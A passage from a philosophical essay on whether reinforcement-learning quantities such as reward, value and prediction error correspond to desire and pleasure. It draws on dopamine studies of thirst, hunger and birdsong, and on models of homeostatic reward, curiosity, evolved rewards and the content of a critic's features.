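The late response also doesn't look much like δ. These mice had drunk water all their lives, so the taste should have predicted rehydration almost perfectly, leaving little error ten minutes later. Uncertainty about the exact delay could account for some of the response. But a signal that lasts about half an hour and follows the state of the blood is more like r, or a continuous measure of the body's state, than a brief error.

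The signal reaches the dopamine neurons through the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that monitors and regulates the body. When Grove's team silenced a group of inhibitory neurons there, the dopamine neurons stopped responding to water in the stomach. These hypothalamic neurons can excite dopamine neurons indirectly, by inhibiting other cells that normally suppress the dopamine neurons.

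Nutrients may have their own route through the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem. *The Microbiome and Gut Endocannabinoid System in the Regulation of Stress Responses* describes a pathway from the vagal sensory cells on the right side of the body, through the brainstem, to dopamine neurons that supply the dorsal striatum. According to *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors*, animals will work to stimulate the right-side cells that serve the upper gut but not the left-side ones. It is less clear that sugar uses this pathway. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* notes that animals still prefer glucose after surgeons cut the vagus below the diaphragm, and suggests that sensors near the vein from the intestine to the liver may be responsible instead.

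### Hunger without a need for food

Water is more rewarding to a thirsty animal. In mice that had already drunk enough, Grove and colleagues activated the brain cells that normally cause thirst, and the mice drank voraciously. The activation hardly changed dopamine activity on its own, but it made the dopamine neurons respond more strongly when water arrived. Thirst therefore strengthened these neurons' response to the reward without acting as a reward or a penalty itself.

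In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) found that this adjustment is specific to the need. They taught mice that one tone meant food was available and another meant water. In hungry mice, the dopamine response averaged 7.6 units for the food tone and 4.6 for the water tone. In thirsty mice, it averaged 4.4 for the food tone and 8.4 for the water tone.

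Yet most of the dopamine neurons responded to both tones. If hunger just made these cells more excitable, it would have increased their response to water too. The brain therefore probably combines the cue with the need before the signal reaches the dopamine neurons. In the earlier formula for incentive salience, each kind of reward needs its own κ.

The team also used a drug to activate hunger-promoting cells in well-fed mice. The mice then completed 65 per cent of the food trials correctly, up from 22 per cent, and their dopamine neurons responded even more strongly to the food tone than those of mice that had gone without food overnight. The response to the water tone didn't change. So an animal's reward system can treat food as valuable even when the animal doesn't need it, as long as its brain registers a need. This matters for artificial agents because a program can easily store a number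 that serves as a hunger signal, but it is much harder to say what a program could need.

### Reward as a shorter distance to a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned the link between need and reward into a formula. They describe the body's state H as a list of quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and hydration, each with a set point h*, the level the body tries to maintain. The animal's drive D measures how far it is from all its set points together:

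D(H) = (Σ|h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose that n = 4 and m = 2, and that water is the only thing the animal lacks, so that D is the square of the shortage. If the animal is 3 units short and each sip supplies one unit, the first sip has a reward of 9 − 4 = 5, the second 4 − 1 = 3, and the third 1. A fourth sip takes the animal past its set point and has a reward of −1. The reward also depends on other needs. When an animal is 2 units short of water, a sip has a reward of 3 if the animal isn't hungry, but only about 0.8 if it is also 3 units short of food, because hunger then makes up most of D.

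An agent with this reward can't gain by making itself thirsty so that it can enjoy a drink. Moving one unit away from the set point gives a reward of −1, and moving back on the next step gives +1, which is worth only 0.9 if γ = 0.9. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, if an animal discounts the future, the behaviour that collects the most reward also minimises the discounted total of its deviations. They suggest that this is why animals discount. Without discounting, the rewards along any path would add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an animal would have no reason to avoid a dangerous detour.

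The formula has the same structure as the potential-based rewards that Ng and colleagues studied. Take a second agent that gets no reward for drinking, but pays a penalty of (1 − γ)D(H′) at every step, where H′ is its new state. Then add the discounted change in a potential, with Φ = −D:

−(1 − γ)D(H′) + D(H) − γD(H′) = D(H) − D(H′)

This is exactly the homeostatic reward. An agent rewarded for reducing its thirst and another penalized for being thirsty will learn and behave in the same way if their critics start out suitably related. But according to the original reward theory, the first desires water and the second is averse to thirst. The puzzle about the two pole balancers therefore also arises for the best-known formula for how bodies generate rewards, not only for rewards written by programmers.

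In another respect, homeostatic reward fits the original theory better than the pole balancer's r does. The body needs time to absorb water, but dopamine neurons respond at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain estimates K from taste and smell and calculates reward from that estimate. The estimate can be wrong, and they suggest this is why animals seek saccharin, which has no calories. On this proposal, the learning signal depends on a representation that can be mistaken, as Schroeder's definition requires.

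An older experiment cited in support of the proposal used thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters replaced the green key with a yellow one. For one group, pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and the animals quickly learned to peck it, then slowed down as they became less thirsty. For the other group, pecking delivered the same water straight to the stomach, and the animals never learned to peck the key. Yet water delivered by either route was equally effective at making animals stop pecking. This suggests that satisfying a need is partly separate from rewarding the behaviour.

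Taste can't be the only source of primary reward, since Grove's mice did learn from water in their stomachs. The two results are compatible if late signals from the body mainly correct the value of flavours, which an animal's ancestors needed to learn about, and do little to teach arbitrary actions such as pecking a yellow key. The estimate of K would then be partly inherited and partly learned.

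### Song without an outside reward

A bodily deficit can't explain every primary reward. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult, usually his father, and then practises until he can reproduce it. He can do this alone, without getting food or approval for it.

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, tested whether dopamine signals how well a bird sings. While an adult bird sang, a computer played a twentieth of a second of sound over one syllable, slightly under half the times he sang it, so that he seemed to hear himself make a mistake. The team recorded 125 neurons in the region that contains the midbrain dopamine cells. Seventeen of them fired about 75 per cent less after a distorted syllable and about 77 per cent more when the syllable was undistorted. Of the 14 cells shown to be connected to the song area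 of the striatum, 13 responded this way.

The distorted sound reduced dopamine activity only when it was a fault in the bird's own performance, at that moment in the song. When the team played distorted and normal songs to birds that were not singing, the same neurons responded equally to both, so a simple dislike of the sound does not explain the drop.

The responses also depended on expectation. In some birds, the computer distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the predictions should settle at 0.5 and 0.8, so a clean rendition gives an error of 0.5 for the first syllable and 0.2 for the second. Firing after clean renditions rose by 67 and 22 per cent, which fits these errors. The dips after distorted renditions should have been deeper for the rarely distorted syllable, with an error of −0.8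 compared with −0.5, but they were about the same, perhaps because these neurons, like those of monkeys, already fire so slowly that their rate can't fall much further.

Two studies from 2025 followed young birds as they learned naturally. In one of them, *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues scored each rendition of a syllable by its similarity to the bird's eventual adult version. Dopamine in the song area rose when a rendition was better than the last dozen or so and fell when it was worse. Its level matched the quality of the present attempt minus a weighted average of recent ones. This is r − V, where r is the bird's own assessment of the attempt and V is the weighted average. The song also tended to shift toward renditions that had produced more dopamine.

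This reasoning may be circular. If dopamine strengthened random variations, the adult song would resemble those variations even if the bird had no target. Kasdin and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. When a young bird was adding an element of his tutor's syllable to his own, renditions with the element came with more dopamine. The researchers still call for experiments that change dopamine during development, because their recordings alone can't prove that dopamine guides the learning.

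Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, also found that dopamine tracks the quality of each attempt. *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is* (Duke Today, 2025) reports that the birds practised alone in soundproof rooms, and that dopamine rose whenever they sang, but rose more when they sang well for their age. When the researchers blocked dopamine in the song area, the birds kept singing but almost stopped improving. So at least in this part of the brain, the error seems to train the singing but not make the bird sing.

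The bird learns its target song from a tutor. *Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) presents a computer model of how this could happen. As the tutor's song plays, the model learns to cancel the expected sound at each moment, using timing signals from the brain areas that control singing. After training, a correct song produces little activity, while a mistake produces activity that the circuit doesn't cancel. This activity can serve as an error signal, and a simple reinforcement learner trained with it learned to copy the tutor's song accurately.

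If real birds work this way, they acquire part of their reward function by listening, without first being rewarded for it. Like Rigoli's examples, this would count against Butlin's definition of the reward function as innate. Sripada could say that evolution fixed the rule "match the song you memorised" and that experience only supplied the song. But the rule doesn't determine which sounds will be rewarding, so two brothers with different tutors will try to match different songs.

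### Game scores, graders and curiosity

An artificial agent usually gets its reward from a program that checks the state of a task and returns a number. A game's code returns the change in the score, and a pole-balancing simulator checks whether the pole has fallen. When developers train a language model on mathematics problems, a grading program may compare the model's final answer with the correct one and return 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Juechems and Summerfield note that an agent learning Ms. Pac-Man receives the change in score through a dedicated channel, whereas a human player has to see the score and care about it.

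They also point out that a game-playing agent's points disappear as soon as it has learned from them, while an animal's food stays in its body as energy it can use later. This is why a monkey eventually stops working for juice and the experimenter has to end the session. For a standard agent, the thousandth point is worth as much as the first unless the programmer has arranged otherwise.

Programmers can give an artificial agent simulated needs, as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* does with Keramati and Gutkin's approach. The agent's actions change a simulated body, and the program calculates the reward from that body's state. This reproduces satiety and competition between needs. But the agent has nothing to lose unless its continued operation also depends on the simulated body. Even then, the programmer has chosen the set points, whereas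 those of animals evolved.

Curiosity is another source of internal reward. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and the program adds a bonus in proportion to how wrong the prediction was:

r = r(task) + η × (size of the prediction mistake)

Here η sets the strength of the bonus. The agent gets a larger bonus for a larger error in predicting observations, which is a different quantity from δ. Such an agent will explore a maze before it has found any food there. It may also stay in front of a screen of random noise, because it can never learn to predict the noise. Other designs reward an agent for actions with predictable results or for having control over its surroundings. According to Juechems and Summerfield, internal rewards in most of this work supplement the task reward rather than replace it.

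In all these designs, the programmer still writes the rule for the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, let a search procedure choose the rule. They distinguished reward, which the agent learns from, from fitness, which evaluates its whole life as evolution would. Their program gave many candidate reward functions to learning agents and kept the one whose agents achieved the highest average fitness:

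r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. In one simulated world, food appeared inside boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. Fitness depended only on eating. Yet the best reward functions also rewarded agents for opening boxes, so the agents had mastered opening them by the time the food came.

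An observer who saw only the agent's early life would say that it opened boxes for fun, since it had never found food in one. On the original reward theory, the agent might have an intrinsic desire to open boxes, if it represented them in the right way. The programmer chose the fitness measure, the world and the range of candidate rewards, but did not write this reward and might not have thought of it. The reward therefore still has a source outside the agent, but a less direct one. Natural selection is a similarly indirect source of a kitten's reward for chasing string, except that nobody chose the measure of fitness.

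### When the juice stops

One way to find out how far an agent depends on an outside source is to cut the source off. When the experimenter stopped the juice in the earlier example, the error as the tone began was 1, 1 and 0.75 on the first three trials. If the juice never returns, the error goes on falling, to 0.5, 0.31 and 0.19. With the same settings (γ = 1 and α = 0.5), the error on trial n is

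n/2ⁿ⁻¹

The agent therefore keeps producing positive errors for several trials although it receives no reward. These errors can still train the actor. If the agent could produce the tone by pulling a cord, the first few tones would strengthen its tendency to pull.

But negative errors follow each positive error and cancel it. On the third trial, for example, −0.5 and −0.25 follow the +0.75. With γ = 1, the errors in a trial always add up to the reward that arrived during it, because the critic subtracts at each step the value it added at the step before. The critic can move reward to an earlier moment but can't increase the total. In this sense, the tone's power to reward comes from the juice.

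Once the juice stops, how long the tone keeps producing a positive error depends on the learning rate. At α = 0.01, the error at the tone takes about 170 trials to fall by half. At α = 0, it never falls, and the agent computes +1 at every tone and −1 at every missing drop of juice. A persistent response to a cue therefore doesn't show that the cue has become rewarding in itself, because learning may just be slow or have stopped. The same caution applies to Jeong's mice, whose dopamine response to a cue long outlasted their licking.

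The juice is still rewarding when it returns, however long it has been absent. In the artificial agent, this is because of the code that turns juice into r, not anything in the actor or the critic. If the programmer left the juice in place but changed that code to return 0, the agent would produce the same sequence of errors as when the juice stopped, because r is 0 in both cases.

In a mouse, the equivalent of that code is in the tongue, gut, hypothalamus and brainstem. A thirsty mouse has everything needed to make water rewarding before it finds any. Water brings little reward once the mouse has drunk its fill, but it becomes rewarding again when the mouse gets thirsty, and the mouse doesn't have to relearn this. Water also stays rewarding in a different cage, whereas moving the pole balancer's actor and critic to a different simulator makes whatever the new code scores rewarding instead.

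The line between primary and learned reward is less sharp in the mouse than in the program. A tone gets its value from the drink it predicts. The drink's flavour gets some of its value from rehydration, as Grove's experiment with two flavours showed. The mice did not have to learn that rehydration is good. Sweetness seems to lie in between, since animals seek it from birth but can also learn which sweet foods nourish them.

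The finch is the clearest case of a standard that came from outside and then no longer depended on its source. Kasdin's birds left their parents at about 47 days old, and weeks later their dopamine signals still reflected how well they sang. Taking away the father after the bird has memorised his song is therefore unlike taking away the juice, because the bird's brain has kept the standard he supplied and applies it to each new attempt. The learned song still depends on dopamine, however. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found that repeatedly suppressing dopamine signalling as adult birds began to sing made their songs deteriorate gradually and severely.

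An artificial agent can have a retained standard of this kind. Developers often train a network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a language model's answers, and the network keeps scoring answers after the raters have left. The reward model usually runs as a separate program used only for training. If developers built it into the agent and let it score the agent's behaviour from the agent's own perceptions, the agent would keep receiving reward without the raters, just as the finch does without its father.

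### Body, need, stability and history

Unlike a mouse, a typical artificial agent has no body to maintain, no needs, no lasting reward function of its own and no evolutionary history. Which of these differences matter depends on the theory of desire, and some matter under almost none of the theories.

Stability matters in the original reward theory because the theory identifies a desire with a lasting arrangement. A developer who replaces the grading program every week changes what the agent is arranged to treat as reward, so any desires would last a week at most. The theory does not require the arrangement to be permanent, and people's desires change too. But if no part of the arrangement belongs to the agent, as with the pole balancer's reward code, it is hard to say that the agent has the desire even for that week.

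Some people think that only a self-maintaining system can have goals of its own, which makes need a requirement for desire. The animal evidence doesn't support this requirement very well. The mice with artificially activated hunger cells worked for food they didn't need, and it would be strange to deny that they wanted it. A finch that practises its song alone isn't correcting any known bodily deficit. Defenders could reply that the mice have a hunger system only because their ancestors needed food, and that the song will help the finch find a mate. This reply bases the requirement on evolutionary history instead of present need.

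On theories such as Shea's, a state's content comes from the process that shaped it. Shea accepts learning and design as well as natural selection, so a lack of ancestors wouldn't prevent an artificial agent's states from having content. Schroeder's learning signal depends instead on how a creature is organised now. If a mouse with no ancestors formed by chance, with a working hypothalamus and dopamine system, water would train it just as it trains other mice. Whether its signals would represent water depends on which theory of content is correct, and the same question arises for a program.

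On the motivational view, the four differences matter only when they change what an agent is disposed to do, for instance because an agent without satiety never stops. Pober's revised theory is almost as undemanding, since it requires a system that predicts reward but doesn't specify where the reward comes from. Having a body may matter more on a theory that identifies desire with pleasure, if pleasure depends on feeling the body's state.

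## Whether the error signal is closer to pleasure than to desire

The temporal-difference error δ measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the critic predicted. People are pleased when they get an unexpected bonus and disappointed when a promised one doesn't come. But they can want a bonus for months without being surprised by anything. This suggests that δ is closer to pleasure than to desire. On this reading, fully predicted juice produces an error of 0 even though the animal still wants it, because the juice is no better than the animal expected.

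### Pleasure as a sense of desire satisfaction

Schroeder accepts a version of this reading alongside the reward theory of desire. *Pleasure, Displeasure, and Representation* (2001) argues that pleasure and displeasure are two ends of one scale, like warmth and cold, and that they represent something, as other sensations do. Pleasure represents a net rise in the satisfaction of a person's intrinsic desires, and displeasure a net fall. A later paper, *Unexpected pleasure* (2008), calls the capacity for these feelings "quite literally, a sense modality".

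People can use pleasure to find out what they want. In an example that Schroeder credits to the philosopher William Lycan, someone who can't decide between two options assigns each to one face of a coin and tosses it. If the result pleases them, they probably wanted that option all along. In actor-critic notation, if one option is worth 1 and the other 0, the value estimate V is 0.5 while the coin is in the air, and the error δ is +0.5 or −0.5 when it lands. The person is already pleased or disappointed, though they haven't received anything yet. The method works only if the desire was there before the pleasure that reveals it.

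According to Katz's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder holds that the dopamine signal normally causes pleasure by reaching the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. Katz doubts that pleasure has a single location in the brain. He also thinks the dopamine signal is too mixed to represent desire satisfaction, since some dopamine neurons respond to pain, at least when the animal seems to have a chance of controlling it.

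Katz also objects that people enjoy things they fully expect, such as the same breakfast every morning. This is a serious problem if pleasure measures improvement over expectation, as it does in *Three Faces of Desire*. But in a footnote to the 2001 paper, Schroeder suggested a different baseline, an average over the fairly recent past. Suppose juice worth 1 arrives on one step in ten. Fully expected juice is no better than the critic predicted, but it is 0.9 better than the average step. The second baseline therefore allows for expected pleasures, but it doesn't explain Katz's other example, a pleasantly relaxed mood, because a long enough spell of relaxation would become the average.

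### Happiness defined as δ

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply a similar idea to artificial agents. They leave open whether such agents consciously feel anything. They want a measure of happiness that does not depend on the units or zero point of the reward, uses only information the agent has, allows comparisons between agents, and agrees with data from people.

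Reward itself fails the first test, because a programmer could add 5 to every reward and make the agent "happier" without materially changing its problem. Daswani and Leike therefore call reward "pleasure" and define happiness as δ, computed from value estimates that can depend on everything the agent has experienced so far.

Rescaling the rewards does not change the sign of δ once the critic has adapted. The two pole balancers compared earlier also fit the idea, because their errors always have the same sign when their critics are suitably related. However, one agent's errors are 19 times as large as the other's, and it would be odd to conclude that it is 19 times as happy. Daswani and Leike accept that their definition largely fails the comparability test.

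"A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents" divides happiness into payout, the reward received minus the reward expected, and good news, the change in what the agent expects later. In the paper's example, Mary is on a plane and gets a free drink just before an announcement that the engines have failed. If the drink is worth 1 and the announcement lowers the value of her future from 100 to 20, her happiness is about 1 − 80 = −79 (with γ close to 1). If Mary had been convinced from the start that the plane would crash, the announcement would hardly change her expectations, and she would be happy about the drink.

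Daswani and Leike prove that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of 0. They connect this with evidence that people often return to their usual level of happiness after winning a lottery or becoming disabled. But the result also applies to an agent that receives −100 at every step and knows it will. With γ = 0.9, its value is −1,000, so δ = −100 − 900 + 1,000 = 0. If the programmer fixed its prediction at −2,000 and prevented it from learning, δ would be +100 at every step. By their definition, this agent would always be happy, although its life would be just as bad. So δ measures at most how an agent's life compares with its expectations, not how good its life is.

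### Money, gambles and mood

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) tested how people's happiness depends on reward and expectation. In a brain scanner, 26 people each made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment. Their money rose from £20 to £28.51 on average, but their happiness didn't rise. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 60 at the start and 54 at the end, which was not a significant change.

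A model based on recent events explained about 47 per cent of the variation in the ratings:

happiness = w₀ + Σ fʲ[w₁C + w₂E + w₃(R − E)]

The sum runs over past trials, and j counts how many trials ago each took place. C is the certain amount, if the person took it. If they gambled, E is the gamble's average payoff and R is what it paid. The weights w measure how much each quantity matters, and f is a forgetting factor, which averaged 0.61. A pound won five trials ago therefore had about 8 per cent of the effect of a pound won just now.

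If w₂ and w₃ were equal, E would cancel out and happiness would depend only on winnings. But w₃ was larger, so a higher expected payoff made people less happy with the same outcome. Winning nothing lowered their happiness if they could have won £2 and raised it if they could have lost £2. A higher expected payoff also raised happiness before the outcome. In a follow-up experiment that concealed half the outcomes, people were happier after choosing gambles with a higher average payoff, even if they never learned the result. This resembles good news in Daswani and Leike's sense.

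The same pattern appeared in 18,420 people who played for points on their phones. A preregistered replication from 2021 mostly confirmed the original results, according to FORRT's replication database. Daswani and Leike also tested their definition on the phone data, but the result was inconclusive. Their definition had an average correlation with happiness of 0.56, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge's model and 0.59 for a model that used only rewards. Players expected to win close to nothing on average, so rewards and prediction errors were nearly the same.

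The link between this happiness and dopamine is weaker. Activity in the ventral striatum during the gambles correlated with later happiness, but Rutledge and colleagues found no significant evidence that the gambles affected happiness through this activity. Happiness also lasted for several trials, so it was more like a fading sum of errors than a single δ. Kishida and Sands, in *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value*, argue that dopamine alone can't explain how feelings change. They describe an investment game in which dopamine in players' striatum normally rose after a better-than-expected gain, but this response shrank or reversed if the player had bet little and so missed a larger gain. Regret might behave like this, but a plain critic's δ doesn't depend on what other actions would have brought.

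### Winning without caring how much

Participants in the gambling task could see the odds, so they didn't have to learn anything. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on races between two cars and learn from the results which car was better. The better car won 80 per cent of the time. In one version it was always the same car, and in the other it changed every 20 races. Each car also displayed a prize in points, which was random and unrelated to its chance of winning.

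This design separates two prediction errors. Suppose someone thinks their car has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and it wins. The error about winning is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, whatever the prize. The error about reward is 4 points if the prize was 10, and 20 points if it was 50. Only the first error helps the person learn which car is better.

Participants cared about the prizes when they chose. When the less likely winner had the higher expected payoff, they picked it in 61 per cent of cases in the stable version and 76 per cent in the changing one. But their happiness followed the error about winning more closely than the error about reward. The error about winning explained 50 per cent of the variation in happiness in the stable version and 44 per cent in the changing one, compared with 38 and 39 per cent for the error about reward.

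If people want what they choose, these participants wanted big prizes, yet the size of the prize did little to explain how happy they were when they won. This supports separating desire from pleasure and, if r is the number of points, counts against identifying happiness with δ. Treating winning as the true reward would leave out the prizes, which participants also worked for. Expectations may not have mattered much, since a model that only counted recent wins and losses predicted happiness about as well as the best model with prediction errors. *Hidden Reward* (2024) recommends testing whether concepts from reinforcement learning apply to feelings instead of assuming that they do.

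### Liking as a first estimate

The pleasure of a sweet taste differs from happiness about a win. Researchers measure "liking" in animals by their facial reactions to tastes. Opioids affect these reactions, but changing dopamine has little effect on them, which is hard to explain if all pleasure comes from a dopamine error signal.

Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that liking is a quick estimate of what a food will turn out to be worth. An animal needs nutrients, but digestion takes so long that it can't easily tell which food supplied them. Taste provides an estimate at once. Dayan treats this estimate as a potential, Φ, of the kind that designers use to guide a learner without changing which behaviour is best. With γ = 1, the error becomes

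δ = r + [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

The liking is the rise in Φ when the animal tastes the food. When digestion delivers the actual reward r, Φ falls back to 0. Dayan compares liking to a loan that digestion repays. In a simulation, he gave a learner three foods that differed in sweetness and nutrition:

| Food | Liking at the taste | Reward from digestion | First δ at the taste | First δ at digestion | Value after long training |
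|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sweet, very nutritious | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Very sweet, no nutrition | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The simulated learner was quickly attracted to the very sweet food, but the attraction faded, while it slowly came to value the nutritious but unsweetened food. As far as Dayan knows, nobody has run this experiment on animals.

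On this account, pleasure is one contribution to δ, not δ itself or r, and it can persist after the animal learns to expect it. Once a tone reliably predicts the moderately sweet food, V falls by 1 at the taste as Φ rises by 1, so δ is 0 although the liking is still 1. This explains how someone can enjoy the same breakfast every morning. It also means that "pleasure" covers at least two things, the liking of a taste and the satisfaction of doing better than expected, and only the second resembles δ.

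### Good and bad feelings in machines

Some recent work asks whether artificial agents could have valenced experiences, conscious experiences that feel good or bad. In a 2026 talk, Butlin suggests that such an experience must be about something current or imagined, such as a taste or an action, and must motivate the agent to treat it as good or bad, for example by approaching it or learning to repeat it. On this view, the state must also be conscious, and it may have to influence action through further thought instead of triggering it directly.

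Butlin denies that a simple network has an experience that evaluates an input if the reward arrives only after the network has processed it. But the Go program AlphaGo has a network that evaluates possible future positions and so influences the program's next move, even when it is no longer learning. Butlin considers this a candidate for meeting every condition except consciousness, but the evaluation is the value estimate V, not the error δ. The main difficulty is saying which responses count as evaluations. If past conditioning makes someone turn left at a junction, the turn doesn't show that the junction feels good or bad, and Butlin acknowledges that the account needs a fuller way to exclude such cases.

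Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, makes the much stronger claim that valence is identical to prediction error relative to a goal, with δ as the example from reinforcement learning. Berg argues that learning needs an error whose sign marks better or worse, and that separating this sign from a feeling makes no more sense than separating heat from molecular motion. If Berg is right, training an AI system already involves feeling, and so does learning within a prompt.

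The argument shows that a learner needs a signed quantity, but not that the quantity feels like anything. A thermostat's error is signed too. Berg excludes thermostats because they don't learn, but it isn't clear why using a signed error to change later behaviour would make it felt. Berg also says that an agent feels bad when it expects a large penalty and receives it, even though its prediction error is minimal. That is plausible, but it is the same case as the agent that always gets −100, and if such an agent feels bad while δ is 0, valence can't be δ.

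### Looking for desire in r or V

If δ corresponds to pleasure, desire must correspond to another term in the formula. An outcome can please or disappoint only someone who already cared about it, and δ likewise depends on rewards and predictions that the agent has before it computes the error. Desire would then correspond to r, as in the original reward theory, or V, as in Pober's revised one.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers argues that desire is built from pleasure, because to desire something is to represent it as pleasant, and he objects to any explanation of pleasure by desire. When people consider a plan, they imagine the outcome, and the pleasure they feel at the thought becomes part of how they represent it. This can't work if the pleasure they anticipate is δ. An agent with accurate predictions should expect an average error of 0 from whatever it usually does, so it would stop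 desiring even its favourite things once it knew them well. Carruthers's view works better if the anticipated pleasure is r, or liking in Dayan's sense. The desire is then a prediction of that pleasure, which again resembles V.

Knowing when an agent is pleased would not settle the choice between r and V. The juice agent and the tone agent described earlier would be pleased and disappointed at the same moments, although they have different desires according to the original reward theory.

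## What a critic's features say about the content of desire

A desire is always a desire for something. A theory that locates desire in an agent's rewards or value estimates therefore has to explain how those numbers come to be about a coin, a drink or an upright pole. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a mental state is about. The temporal-difference error δ arguably has content, but that content doesn't include an object of desire.

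### What the error is about

In 2014 Nicholas Shea argued that reward prediction errors are metarepresentations, which means that they represent something about the content of other representations. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post that shares its title with Shea's paper, explains the idea with a price tag. The remark that the price was higher last week is a metarepresentation because it is about the tag's content, while the remark that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is not, because it is about the tag but not its content.

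Suppose a critic predicts a reward of 0.4 for an action and the reward is 1, so δ = 0.6. On Shea's view, this signal has two contents. It represents that the estimate differs from the feedback by 0.6, and it directs the critic to raise the estimate in proportion. With a learning rate of α = 0.5, the critic raises it to 0.7. If a fault produced the same signal when the estimate was correct, the signal would be false, and following it would make the estimate worse.

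Shea's example uses a simplified agent that gets its reward immediately after each action. In the full formula, r is often 0, and δ is then the difference between γV(s′) and V(s). Both come from the critic, so the error is even more clearly about the agent's own estimates.

This content doesn't include what the reward was, such as juice or coins. An error of 0.6 can follow a sip of juice or a good chess move, and either way it represents only that some estimate was 0.6 too low. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, argues that an error signal implicitly represents both how a system is doing and how it should be doing, which he loosely compares to a belief and a desire. But the only standard built into δ is that the estimate should match the feedback, so an agent that expects −100 at every step and always gets it meets that standard perfectly.

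One could say that the error inherits an object from the estimate it corrects, so that if V is about juice, δ is about an estimate concerning juice. In that case, V must get its content from somewhere other than δ. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, distinguish between how a representation gets its content and how a system keeps it accurate. Errors can correct an estimate without determining what it is about.

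Pain and Mann also point out that the standard critic has only a single estimate of reward for each behaviour and no model of what causes what. They think a model can get content by resembling the world's structure, as a map resembles a city. A single number has no structure that could do this. The blog post on Shea's paper makes a related point about brains, that a scale of values isn't enough because each value must also be linked to the thing being valued.

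### Dividing a value between two features

In the 1983 pole balancer, each value belongs to one box, and so to a range of positions and speeds. An agent that plays a video game from the screen encounters far too many different pictures to store a value for each. Its critic is a neural network that turns each picture into features, which are numbers that respond to particular things on the screen. In the simplest design, the value is a weighted sum of the features:

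V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x is how active a feature is and w is how much it counts toward the critic's prediction. A desire may get its object from the feature with the most weight. If that feature responds to coins, the critic predicts reward from coins, and on Pober's revised theory the agent desires coins.

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) describes an experiment that gives this proposal some support. Rats that have repeatedly seen a light come on before food will learn actions that turn on the light, even if no food follows while they are learning. Shea takes this as strong evidence that a representation that used to register a condition can come to make the animal bring that condition about. A feature that detects coins might acquire this second role when it gains a positive weight. But the rats' interest in the light depends on its history with food, so the experiment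 doesn't show that they desire the light for its own sake. Shea also applies his theory only to states simpler than beliefs and desires, such as those that adjust a person's gait.

Even in a very simple critic, it can be unclear which feature matters. Suppose that a coin worth 1 always lies at the right edge of a game's levels, and that the critic has two features, "coin near" and "right edge near". Each is 1 when the thing is near and 0 otherwise. The learning rule changes the weights of active features only:

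w ← w + αδx

Both weights start at 0, and α = 0.25. On the first trial δ = 1, and both weights rise to 0.25. The critic now predicts 0.5, so the second error is 0.5 and both weights rise to 0.375. Each weight approaches 0.5, where the prediction is 1 and the error is 0.

A programmer then moves the coin away from the edge. The table shows what the trained critic computes when the agent arrives from a place with a value of 0 and then either gets the coin or finds none (γ = 1).

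| What is near | V | δ on arrival | δ at the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and edge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edge only | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The even split depends on the starting weights. Training changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. If the coin's weight had started at 0.3 and the edge's at −0.1, they would have ended at 0.7 and 0.3. The split also depends on how strongly each feature responds. If the edge feature had a value of 2 when active, perhaps because a wall fills more of the screen, its weight would grow twice as fast as the coin's. Starting from 0, the edge would end up contributing 0.8 to the prediction and the coin 0.2.

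All these critics predict reward equally well in training, so the training rewards can't determine how a critic divides the value between the coin and the edge. The reward function does distinguish the two, but this makes no difference until they are in different places. If the agent kept learning once they were, the errors in the last column would raise the coin's weight to 1 and lower the edge's to 0.

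### Coin, edge, either or reward

Before any such correction, the agent might want the coin, the edge, either of them, or the reward itself. "Either" is a less natural description than it seems, because a critic that valued having either one would predict 1 whenever at least one was near. This critic predicts 0.5 for each and 1 for both, so the agent might also want "a coin at the edge".

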